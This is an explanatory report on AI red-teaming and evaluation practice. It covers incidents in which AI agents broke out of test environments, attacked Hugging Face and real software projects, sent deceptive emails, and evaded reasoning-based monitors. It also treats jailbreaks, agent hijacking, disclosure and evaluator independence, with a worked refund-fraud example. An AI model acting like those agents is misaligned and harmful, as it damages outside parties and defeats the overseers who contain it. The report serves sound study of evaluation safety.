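OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so outsourcing can't be the whole explanation. Some reports, including the one in The Irish Times, wrongly connect the attack with Irregular. It began in OpenAI's research environment, where the models were allowed to reach outside only through a service that supplied software packages. OpenAI found that, from 8 July, its agents reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day in that service, a security flaw that the software's makers didn't yet know about. The agents then used credentials left exposed online and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

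The two failures had different technical causes. Irregular's environments had an open internet connection, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier that its engineers had built and trusted. Checking that the internet was unreachable would have exposed Irregular's fault but probably not OpenAI's. In-house teams also make simpler mistakes. When Anthropic examined its internal evaluations in August, it found several faulty configurations that models had used, although none had led to external harm.

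When a developer uses an outside tester, duties can get lost between the two organizations, and the tester may serve several developers from the same faulty set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore calls the case a problem in the "evaluation supply chain". But a shared supplier can also make incidents easier to detect. Three other developers learned about their own incidents because Anthropic had found the fault. If each had built a separate environment with a separate fault, they would have learned much less from Anthropic's search.

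### The remedies

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Internal tests resumed after a brief pause, but external tests of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks", Reuters reported. The external tests had resumed by 31 August, when the company published new conditions for outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several more layers.

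Testers must verify before every evaluation that the environment's only outside connection is the one to the model. In the Irregular case, an engineer could have found the fault in minutes by trying to open a public website from the test machines, and even a 48-hour job has time for that. The developer should also see the result, because if Irregular's engineers had believed that Anthropic wanted internet access, they would have found the connection open and carried on. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which addresses the risk of such a misunderstanding.

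Anthropic also wants the model under test to try to escape before the real runs begin, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment. A simpler check could have found Irregular's fault. The Hugging Face attack better supports this measure, because a trial escape might have revealed the flaw in the package service while a second barrier was still in place.

Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work, since each of the runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of activity. In a closed environment, a monitor can flag any connection to a public address as a fault, whatever its purpose. Judging the model's individual actions is harder, and Irregular points out that ordinary security monitors are of little use in such tests because a model doing its job constantly looks like an attacker. Whoever sets up the network monitor needs the same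 documentation as the testers, so that they know the network should be closed.

Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning are less dependable. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old incidents, they missed the attack by Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably.

A unique fictional name would have prevented some of the attacks but not the malicious package or the 9,000-target scan. Somebody can register a domain after the engineers have checked it, so Irregular now intends to check names before each run. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as ".test", under which nobody can register a public domain. Using one would prevent an accidental match but would make the exercise look more artificial.

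Clearer instructions take little effort but are less certain to work. Anthropic asks testers to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to tell the model not to use the internet rather than that there is no internet. Irregular had given the models their target's internal addresses, but, according to Anthropic, no prompt in its four incidents limited where they could look. The repeats suggest that limits would have restrained Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5.

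Testers must also confirm that a task has a solution, since a model that can't reach its target may look for another one. This requirement could conflict with some of Irregular's methods, because the firm sometimes sets an impossible task on purpose and scores the techniques the model tries. Those scores are informative about the model's ability, but an impossible task also gives the model a reason to look for another target.

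#### Run records and the right to learn later

No record would have stopped these attacks, but good ones would have shortened the search for them. A commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, with these entries:

- the version of the environment and its software
- the network access actually in force
- the list of targets
- the model and the state of its safeguards
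- whether other customers shared the environment
- where to find the stored evidence.

The network entry has to come from a measurement. If Irregular had copied "no internet access" from its test plans, the entry would have been wrong for every run with an open connection. With measured entries, Anthropic could have listed all of those runs in July, including the January run that its search missed.

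The refund company can estimate how much review time such a record would save. Its contractor sends up to 1,000 automated messages a day for 15 days, so the logs may hold 15,000 short exchanges. Four months after release, the contractor discovers that one version of its test shop could reach the real payment provider. If the record shows that 1,400 exchanges used that version, a reviewer who needs two minutes for each will finish in about 47 hours. Without the record, she has to read all 15,000, which takes 500 hours.

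She may also find that the evidence is gone, because the specimen terms require the contractor to delete it 30 days after the retest. Deletion protects personal data, but it would prevent any later investigation. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, so the company should keep the run record, which contains no conversations, for at least a year. It should either keep the network logs just as long or accept that it may never learn what left the test shop.

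SC Media also proposes two contract terms. The first requires the evaluator to tell a customer about a serious defect in any environment the customer's runs passed through, even if the defect was found in someone else's test. The second lets the customer ask the evaluator to check all its past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

OpenAI and Google received such a warning from Irregular within days of Anthropic's discovery. Whether their contracts required it isn't public. The terms would probably matter more to a small customer, which can't count on an evaluator to warn it voluntarily when the evaluator's largest clients are in the news. The terms take effect only after someone has found the defect, so they couldn't have shortened the months when nobody was looking for it.

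The customer should also have a duty to notify the evaluator. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and told Irregular on the following Monday. Nothing published suggests that another model got out over that weekend, but Irregular couldn't warn its other customers until it knew about the fault. The refund company and its contractor could agree to tell each other about any suspected gap on the day they notice it, even if they don't yet know the details.

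### Tests that need the internet

Irregular and the UK's AISI both argue that some tests need controlled internet access. Real attackers look things up and download tools, so a model tested in a sealed environment may appear less dangerous than it is. Its developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

On 25 July, AISI began a test with internet access deliberately switched on. The instructions named the simulated networks the models could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how the models might use the open internet. AISI later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which, among other things, registered accounts with outside services and briefly exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. Mythos 5 went further, planting malicious code in a real software project and sending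 deceptive emails to real developers, according to The Record.

AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. The model spent three days emailing strangers, which is a long time but far shorter than the months that passed in the Irregular case. AISI probably did better partly because it knew the connection was open and had reason to watch it.

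Anthropic's outside testers work without internet access by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs access, Anthropic and the tester first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. This condition is sensible, though it is hard to establish that detection and halting are reliable for a model that nobody has tested yet. Allowing only a few approved connections reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through the one service they had permission to use.

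The same question comes up on a small scale with the refund assistant. Dishonest customers may send it links to a courier's tracking page, so the contractor would like the test shop to have access to the courier's website. The contractor can instead copy 50 tracking pages into the test shop. The testers will then miss any fraud that depends on a page changing during the conversation, but the courier won't receive invented complaints and the network can stay closed.

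## Handing findings back and checking the fixes

On day 26, one of the contractor's Portuguese-speaking testers orders a £300 coat in the test shop, to be paid for in ten instalments. She pays the first £30, tells the assistant that the coat arrived torn, and gets a £300 refund. In her notebook she writes "Full refund on instalment order, PT". The note is accurate, but it doesn't contain enough detail for anyone at the company to fix the problem.

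### From a note to a closed finding

The finding goes through eight steps before the company can close it, and each step relies on details that someone wrote down earlier.

| Step | What happens to the instalment finding | What a poor record loses |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The tester saves the whole conversation and the order, then repeats the attack ten times and gets two payouts | A screenshot of the last message doesn't show which earlier remark persuaded the assistant |
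| Reproduction | A company engineer runs the conversation 20 times on Snapshot 14 and gets three payouts | Without the snapshot number, she tries the current version, sees nothing wrong and rejects the finding |
| Matching | The triage staff compare it with the flaws they already know, 58 in the earlier example | If the list contains only entries like "wrong refund", they merge two different flaws and the company repairs one |
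| Severity | They record a loss of £270 and a success rate of 15% | The single word "high" doesn't show whether the loss or the success rate caused concern |
| Owner | The refund tool's engineers take it | If the form names only "the assistant", the chat's engineers and the tool's engineers wait for each other |
| Fix | The engineers describe the change and give the new snapshot a number | "Fixed" doesn't tell the testers what else the change might have affected |
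| Retest | The contractor repeats the attack and tries new versions of it | With only the original wording, the testers check one story and miss the weakness behind it |
| Permanent test | The company adds the attack to its nightly run | Without a stated correct answer, nobody knows a year later whether a £30 refund is a pass |

Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI commonly asks red teamers to record the prompts and answers, the category, a risk level on a fixed scale and the reasons for that level. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's red team also separates the weakness that allowed an attack from the attack's impact. This helps match findings to repairs, because two frauds that each cost £270 may need different repairs, while a fraud and a privacy leak may have the same cause.

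Forms for the public vary far more. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the product it was used through and the user's location, which can determine the applicable law. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Only two include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients called this critical for deciding what to fix first.

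Longer forms discourage people from reporting anything. Longpre and colleagues therefore built a form with six required fields, which asks further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. The refund company would need a compromise like this for reports from its customers, but it can insist on a full record from the contractor's testers because it pays them by the day.

Testers shouldn't save every kind of evidence, though. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, possessing them or submitting them as proof may be illegal, and few of the 12 systems give any guidance on this.

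### What a clean retest proves

As its first fix, the blue team adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to check how much the customer has paid. The engineer reruns the tester's conversation 20 times and gets no payouts, down from three in 20 before the change. That drop alone may not be enough to close the finding.

But suppose the repaired assistant still pays out 13.9% of the time. The chance of 20 attempts in a row without a payout is then 0.861^20, or 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the retest therefore can't exclude a payout rate of up to about 14%:

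1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At that rate, a dishonest customer would need about seven tries on average. The improvement over the original result could be due to chance. If the new line had no effect and three of the 40 attempts succeeded, all three would fall in the first 20 about 12% of the time.

More clean attempts lower the upper limit, which is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, or about 1% after 300. A computer can run 300 conversations overnight and compare each refund with the amount paid. Where people have to judge the answers, that many attempts quickly becomes expensive. When Microsoft's red team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Even 50 clean results would leave an upper limit of about 6%.

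Repeating one conversation 300 times tests only that conversation. In the retest on days 53–57, the contractor's testers invent new versions. The assistant pays out in 4 of 100, mostly when the customer claims to have paid off the balance in a shop, because the blue team's fix covered only one story.

The refund tool's engineers then add a rule to the tool itself that caps total refunds on an order at the payments the company has received for it. This repair is much easier to check because an ordinary program gives the same result every time. The engineers can read the code and try a dozen orders, including one where the customer asks for £30 twice. Success rates matter most for repairs that depend on the model's judgment, which is a good reason to avoid such repairs when money is involved.

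The company should also retest with honest customers. If payment records update only at night, a shopper who paid off her coat that morning will get back £30 instead of £300. Microsoft's red team warns that repairs can introduce new risks, and a retest that used only fraud attempts would miss this error.

The fix needs a retest in English too, even though the finding was in Portuguese. Microsoft found that its Phi-3.5 models, whose safety training was only in English, refused harmful requests surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. A fix may carry over between languages in the same way, but the company can't assume it will.

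The contractor is a better choice for the retest than the blue team, which has a reason to stop at the first clean result. Outside teams don't always check the fixes, however. For example, METR and the research group Redwood didn't verify OpenAI's fixes after the Hugging Face attack.

### Turning findings into permanent tests

To turn the instalment fraud into a reusable test, the company needs a set of prompts, a statement of what the assistant should do and an automatic way to judge the result. Red teamers can supply the prompts and their own judgments of the answers, which show the test's designers which answers should pass and which should fail. In the coat example, a few lines of code can check that the refund doesn't exceed the payments.

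OpenAI's early examples were harder to judge. Open-ended red teaming of DALL-E 3 found weaknesses in how it handled images likely to spread misinformation, sexual images and images of self-harm. OpenAI turned some of these topics into automated tests with GPT-4 as the judge. A model judge can make mistakes, so someone has to compare a sample of its verdicts with a person's.

With GPT-4o, the problem was that the model imitated users' voices. OpenAI used the red teamers' data to develop safeguards and tests that detect when the model departs from its preset voice. Because OpenAI had the recordings and not just a written description of the flaw, it was also able to use their many voices and accents to check whether the model performed and refused equally well for different speakers.

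A finding can also lead to a broader test. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text. That discovery mattered more than the prompts they used, and OpenAI then studied whether one model could write a hidden message that another could read.

### Findings without a rule, and disputes over severity

Suppose the contractor also reports that the assistant advised a customer whose coat was too small to call it faulty, because faulty goods get a faster refund. The assistant didn't overpay anyone, and no company rule covers such advice. If the triage form offers only "violation" and "no violation", a busy employee will choose "no violation" and close the finding.

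Ahmad and colleagues call this sorting a key challenge after a campaign. When no policy covers an example, OpenAI's teams must decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave. The refund company might decide that the assistant may explain the refund rules but may not suggest a reason the customer hasn't given. It has to decide this before the repair, because otherwise there is no standard for a retest to pass or fail. Outside testers may still disagree with the company about what is acceptable. The company should keep their objection on record, since a later customer complaint may prove them right.

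Disputes over severity often arise because the teams rate different things. The contractor rates the instalment fraud "high" because one success costs the company £270. The head of the blue team rates it "low" because it failed in 17 of 20 attempts. But a fraudster can try repeatedly. If each try has a 15% chance of success and nobody bans her account, ten tries give her an 80% chance of at least one payout (1 − 0.85^10). The contractor's rating is therefore more accurate, unless the company can show that it would catch her after two or three tries.

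Even a careful rating can be wrong when a flaw looks harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two software flaws that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

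A triage team that had closed both flaws as harmless would have had no reason to reconsider them. The refund company should keep low-rated findings searchable by component. When its teams disagree on a rating, it should record both ratings and the reasons for them. It can use the higher rating to prioritize the repair until someone has evidence for the lower one.

### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

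Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the repairs. For the Phi-3 language models, Microsoft used "break-fix cycles", alternating attacks and repairs over several rounds to make the models resist a wide range of attacks. The red team thinks attackers and defenders who work together continuously may achieve more than a single round of testing. This is plausible, but the team's account gives no success rates before and after the repairs, so readers can't tell how much each round achieved.

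Two company posts from 12 September 2025 give more detail about access: OpenAI's account and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

| Work | Access | Findings and repairs | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with CAISI, July 2025 | Early access to ChatGPT Agent, then the released product | Two flaws that worked in combination. OpenAI fixed them within one business day | OpenAI mentions none by CAISI |
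| OpenAI with UK AISI, from May 2025 | Prototype safeguards, models without certain guardrails, internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor for it | More than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed product settings, enforcement and the training of its filters | AISI attacked the strengthened safeguards again, with meetings about once a week |
| Anthropic with both institutes | Several versions of its filters, models with anything from no protection to full protection, design documents and live filter scores | Several ways past the filters. Anthropic patched some and redesigned its safeguards after another | The institutes tested successive versions, before and after release |

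The one-day repair doesn't show how quickly a developer can retrain a filter. OpenAI gives no repair times for the flaws that AISI reported, and Anthropic gives none at all, although it kept daily contact with the institutes during critical phases.

Anthropic's redesign is the closest parallel to the refund cap. After testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic decided that patching that jailbreak alone would leave the underlying weakness in place. OpenAI instead used the universal jailbreaks that AISI found as a fixed set to measure and improve its monitoring.

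OpenAI switched off account bans for AISI, an advantage no real attacker would have. This let the testers work faster but made their successes a poor guide to the danger from ordinary users. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. Confirming this would require a separate test with the bans switched on.

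Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose products improved. NIST (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirm that the collaborations took place, but refer readers to the companies' posts for details. None of the four accounts gives success rates for the same attacks before and after a fix.

The arrangements are also voluntary, and developers haven't extended them to every later model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* again credits the two institutes with concrete improvements. But in 2026 AISI couldn't properly check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, even though it had found the flaw that OpenAI was repairing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without prior testing by AISI.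 Later testing can still find flaws, as eWeek acknowledges, but Anthropic can no longer change the safeguards in response before launch.

### Flaws that nobody can fully repair

The refund cap works because the company knows how much each customer has paid, but it doesn't know whether a coat arrived torn. A customer can send a forged photograph, and no training will make the assistant recognise every forgery.

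Sinha and colleagues recommend treating such an unpatchable flaw as a class and recording each working attack as a separate entry within it. Cybersecurity teams already keep separate catalogues for types of weakness and for particular vulnerabilities. The refund company's class might be "the assistant believes claims it can't check", with one entry for forged photographs and another for forged letters from couriers. The company can close an entry when a repair stops that attack, but the class stays open. If the company recorded only the separate attacks, a manager who saw nine closed findings might think the weakness was gone.

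Other parts of the system have to limit the damage. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of processor flaws with no general fix. The industry patches known attacks where it can and adds safeguards that make new ones more expensive. Microsoft's red team similarly aims to make attacks on AI cost more than they bring in.

Suppose a forged photograph wins a £300 refund one time in ten, and a fraudster can make three attempts an hour, earning £90 an hour on average. If an employee checks every claim above £20 and rejects all her larger ones, she can earn only £6 an hour from small claims. The assistant still accepts forged photographs as often as before, but most fraudsters will move on to something more profitable. The company should then mark the finding "accepted, with limits" instead of "fixed", and review it if anyone proposes raising the £20 threshold.

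### Flaws that several developers share

Security researchers normally report flaws, including those that several companies share, through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had enough time to fix the flaw. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) describe this process and propose a similar one for AI models, partly because the existing system has no precedent for judging how serious flaws in those models are.

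Disclosure of the training-data flaw that OpenAI patched and Google's models later shared followed the usual process. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, discovered on 11 July 2023 that they could make ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorised in training, some of it potentially private. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. In early August, other people independently found the same behaviour without realising that the text was training data. The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed it 90 days before they published.

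OpenAI's fix was hard for outsiders to judge. CPO Magazine reported that the company had apparently patched the flaw, but that nobody knew how extensive the patch was. According to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat words forever*, ChatGPT began to flag the request that triggered the flaw as a violation of its terms. Blocking a request doesn't remove the memorised text from the model. Nasr, Rando and colleagues later recovered thousands of training passages with two new attacks, described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025).

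In 2023 Nasr and colleagues believed that their attack worked on only one of the commercial models they had tested. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later turned out to have the flaw too, though in a form much less useful to an attacker. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that the model broke off into unrelated text in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but that only 0.35% of that text was verbatim training data.

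Several of the 2023 researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so Google had almost certainly been warned about the flaw. A permanent test for it, run on every new model, would have helped more than another report, although people often cite this case to show that developers need to tell each other about flaws.

In 2026, researchers led by Alexander Panfilov of the University of Tübingen found a way to read models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send to customers' software only in encrypted form. Raymond (2026), in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, reports that Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had warned the companies about a related weakness in May. Panfilov's team ran its tests in early July and reported the flaw to all three companies. The attack no longer worked by the time the team published its findings on 10 August.

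Other people were already trying to do the same thing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes 16,000 attempts in July, from more than 4,000 accounts, to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July. If the companies had used the full standard 90-day wait, it would have been far too long.

The August repairs were also incomplete. That month, the security firm Xint found that a feature for shortening long conversations still exposed the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI fixed the gap on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Panfilov's team had shown that its own attack no longer worked, but it had not ruled out other ways to reach the reasoning. Panfilov said in Assodigitale's *Ricercatori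 estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA* that some reasoning remained extractable and that a full repair would require the companies to redesign their interfaces.

Customers also needed a warning. Raymond reports that the researchers examined 6,708 logs that software developers had published online and found passwords and access keys in the reasoning they recovered. Some users had removed these secrets from the visible conversation without knowing that the encrypted part still contained them. The AI companies could block the attack, but only the owners could change the exposed passwords.

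Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even about flaws their models could have in common. OpenAI did share its findings on hidden reasoning with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and with government channels. But the person who finds a flaw usually has to contact every affected company herself and fill in a different form for each.

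Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to remove this work. The reporter fills in one form, which accepts any kind of flaw, including those that involve no attacker. The researchers base this scope on a 2025 paper that Longpre also led. The system suggests recipients based on which models are affected, and the reporter chooses which developers, security agencies and databases receive the report. It produces the report in a format that computers can sort automatically, and keeps no copy unless she sends it. Several organisations have agreed to connect to the system.

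The designers consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, but they haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that any central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and that small developers may lack the staff to process automated reports. Even without central storage, each additional recipient could leak an unrepaired flaw. Sinha and colleagues expect flaws without a patch to involve more parties and longer waits before publication, which makes leaks more likely.

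The refund contractor may face a small version of this problem. It also tests assistants for other shops, and after day 26 it has good reason to suspect that some of those assistants mishandle instalments too. Its contract with the refund company probably forbids sharing the finding. The company and the contractor could agree in advance that, once the refund cap is in place, the contractor may tell its other clients to check refunds on part-paid orders, without naming the company or describing the conversation that worked.

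## Who can stop a test, delay a release or publish a result

The contractor finishes retesting the refund assistant on day 57 and finds that forged photographs still get a refund one time in ten. It thinks the company should delay the release until an employee can check every large claim. The managers can overrule the contractor and release the assistant on day 60. If the contract forbids the contractor to discuss its work, it can't tell customers that it objected.

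A tester's independence can refer to three different powers. The tester may be able to choose what to test and when the test ends, to make its result count when managers decide on a release, and to tell the public what it found. It can have one of these powers without the others. Most people would call this contractor independent because it is a separate company with its own staff, but that doesn't establish which of these powers it has.

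| Tester | Choosing what to test | Making the result count | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Often proposes the first list, but her managers can cut it | Can argue with the people who decide, who are also her bosses | Needs her employer's permission |
| Paid contractor | Advises, while the client sets the scope and can end the test | Has only the rights that the contract gives it | Usually needs the client's consent |
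| Unpaid evaluator | Chooses its own methods, within the access the developer allows | Can refuse to give a verdict | Can often publish, once the developer has removed confidential material |
| Government institute | Agrees the scope with the developer, which can decline | Can warn the developer and its own government | Decides for itself, unless its political superiors object |

Payment matters less in the table's first column than it appears to. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, independent labs apply their own methods in open-ended tests, and OpenAI offers to pay for this work. Payment also doesn't determine who may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the developer's consent. The American and British government institutes test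 OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, so they have no right of access.

None of these testers can delay a release on their own authority. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the list of evaluations in its *Scheming research*. Anthropic still released the model in February 2026. Employees come closest to having this authority because their company can give their tests a formal role, though it can also change that rule. OpenAI, for example, let alignment evaluations block the internal use of a model.

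### Testers told to let the other side win

For *Organization Matters*, published in November 2025, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li of Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or do closely related work. They found the first participants through social networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to recommend others. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average and covered daily work, tools, stress and dealings with other departments. Two coders first labelled some of the transcripts separately and discussed their disagreements. The team then sorted 266 labels into 31 categories.

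Eleven participants said red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. At that stage, a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a missed launch. The researchers call the reaction to such findings "organizational resistance", and their two clearest examples come from testers at outsourcing firms.

One of these testers recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. He also described a government project in which six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. The other tester worked on weather-prediction software. The managers at first liked the fake disaster reports his team produced with it, because they thought the stories might attract attention on social media. Then the team showed that it could interrupt the system itself through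 an architectural flaw that the defenders could not repair. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

An order like that takes away the power to decide whether to stop a test while the test is under way. It also takes away much of the power to delay a release or publish a result, since nobody can act on a flaw or publish it if the testers never got to examine it.

Team size alone doesn't determine which side leads an exercise. The tester who had faced seventeen engineers also proposed using ChatGPT to rewrite false stories in many versions, which gave his team far more material to attack with. He said the red team eventually led the exercises instead of the blue team, though he may have overstated the effect because the idea was his own.

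The second dynamic is inertia, in which testers find little because their habits or instructions keep them from looking. One participant said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for flaws in that training and fall into the defenders' trap. Another said his manager told him to use his imagination and skip any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. That instruction is risky because old flaws can return with an update, and a team allowed to try only new attacks won't notice them.

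The researchers call the third dynamic "organizational mediocracy", meaning that a company settles for the minimum a regulator will accept. At one social media company, four people each checked AI-written comments for part of a list of banned keywords, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. The expert then wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would target the worst.

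A keyword list would be almost useless for the refund assistant, although it is easy to check and report on. Neither the assistant nor the customer who paid £30 for a coat and got £300 back used a forbidden word.

Some companies did more than regulators asked. One team testing a psychological therapy product arranged for human counsellors to follow up with users who showed signs of distress during the tests, because it felt responsible for the people helping it.

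The testers often had little standing in their organisations. One red team was four part-time interns. At another company, managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. A student or new graduate who finds a flaw in the architecture has to persuade people with much more authority, who may have designed that architecture.

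These accounts show that such pressure exists, but not how common it is. People who recommend each other for interviews may share employers, friends or complaints. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, only two worked for outsourcing firms, and five were university researchers, who had no launch date to meet. The study also had no accounts from the managers involved, and the boss who wanted the blue team to win might have described the fifth day differently. The finding about a government keyword list reflects Chinese rules on content and may not hold elsewhere.

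The researchers recommend red teaming throughout development, when findings are cheaper to act on and meet less resistance, and the interviews support this well. They also suggest bringing in people from outside the organisation, who have fresh ideas and are often freer to speak. The interviews support this suggestion less well, because the two people who described the strongest pressure were already outsiders, working for firms that wanted to keep their clients. A member of the public would at least not face that commercial pressure.

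### Three weeks inside OpenAI

In 2026 METR, a non-profit whose reputation depends on its candour, and the research group Redwood tried an arrangement with far deeper access than outside testers usually get. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August with one researcher each from METR and Redwood. They stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for signs that they are working against OpenAI's intentions, to find out how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could disable or get around it.

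The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and the monitors' settings, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. Soni and Mehraj, reporting for Reuters, add that staff accompanied the two researchers on site, where they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

The evaluators found several weaknesses and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed. They said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards in live use, but they hadn't verified this.

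The evaluators assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already changing it. By the time outsiders read the summary, it described a three-month-old version of the system, and only OpenAI had checked the repairs. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, which relays a CNBC report, notes that the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring. The pilot seems to have helped OpenAI find flaws, but outsiders learn very little from it about whether the monitoring is good enough today.

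The same two organisations had better terms for publication, but less time, when they investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Readers can therefore judge roughly how much the removals matter. But the three investigators had six days on site, or at most 18 person-days, less than a quarter of what the refund company bought from its contractor.

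OpenAI first offered METR's investigators two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were outside their scope, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out.

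### The pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access", and the company said assessors should have editorial independence.

As late as 5 October, however, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One of the sources said the parties had discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

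The companies dispute part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports until the two sides know each other better. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over full reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. This is a better term than METR and Redwood had in the summer pilot.

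The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who has read a developer's training code takes that knowledge to her next job. But as another of the agency's sources observed, information that a lab considers crucial intellectual property may also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a description of how the monitors work would interest both competitors and anyone who wants to know whether the monitors are effective.

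OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with its first four embedded evaluators differ a good deal. The blogger thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares two of the agreements with the summer's work.

| Work | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Three people, six days on site | Mostly the events of one week in July | OpenAI can redact. The evaluators can tell readers whether this affected their conclusions |
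| Monitoring pilot | Two people, three weeks | Escorts, company devices, about a dozen interviews | A broad summary only. OpenAI can redact, and the evaluators can't independently disclose it |
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to, and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
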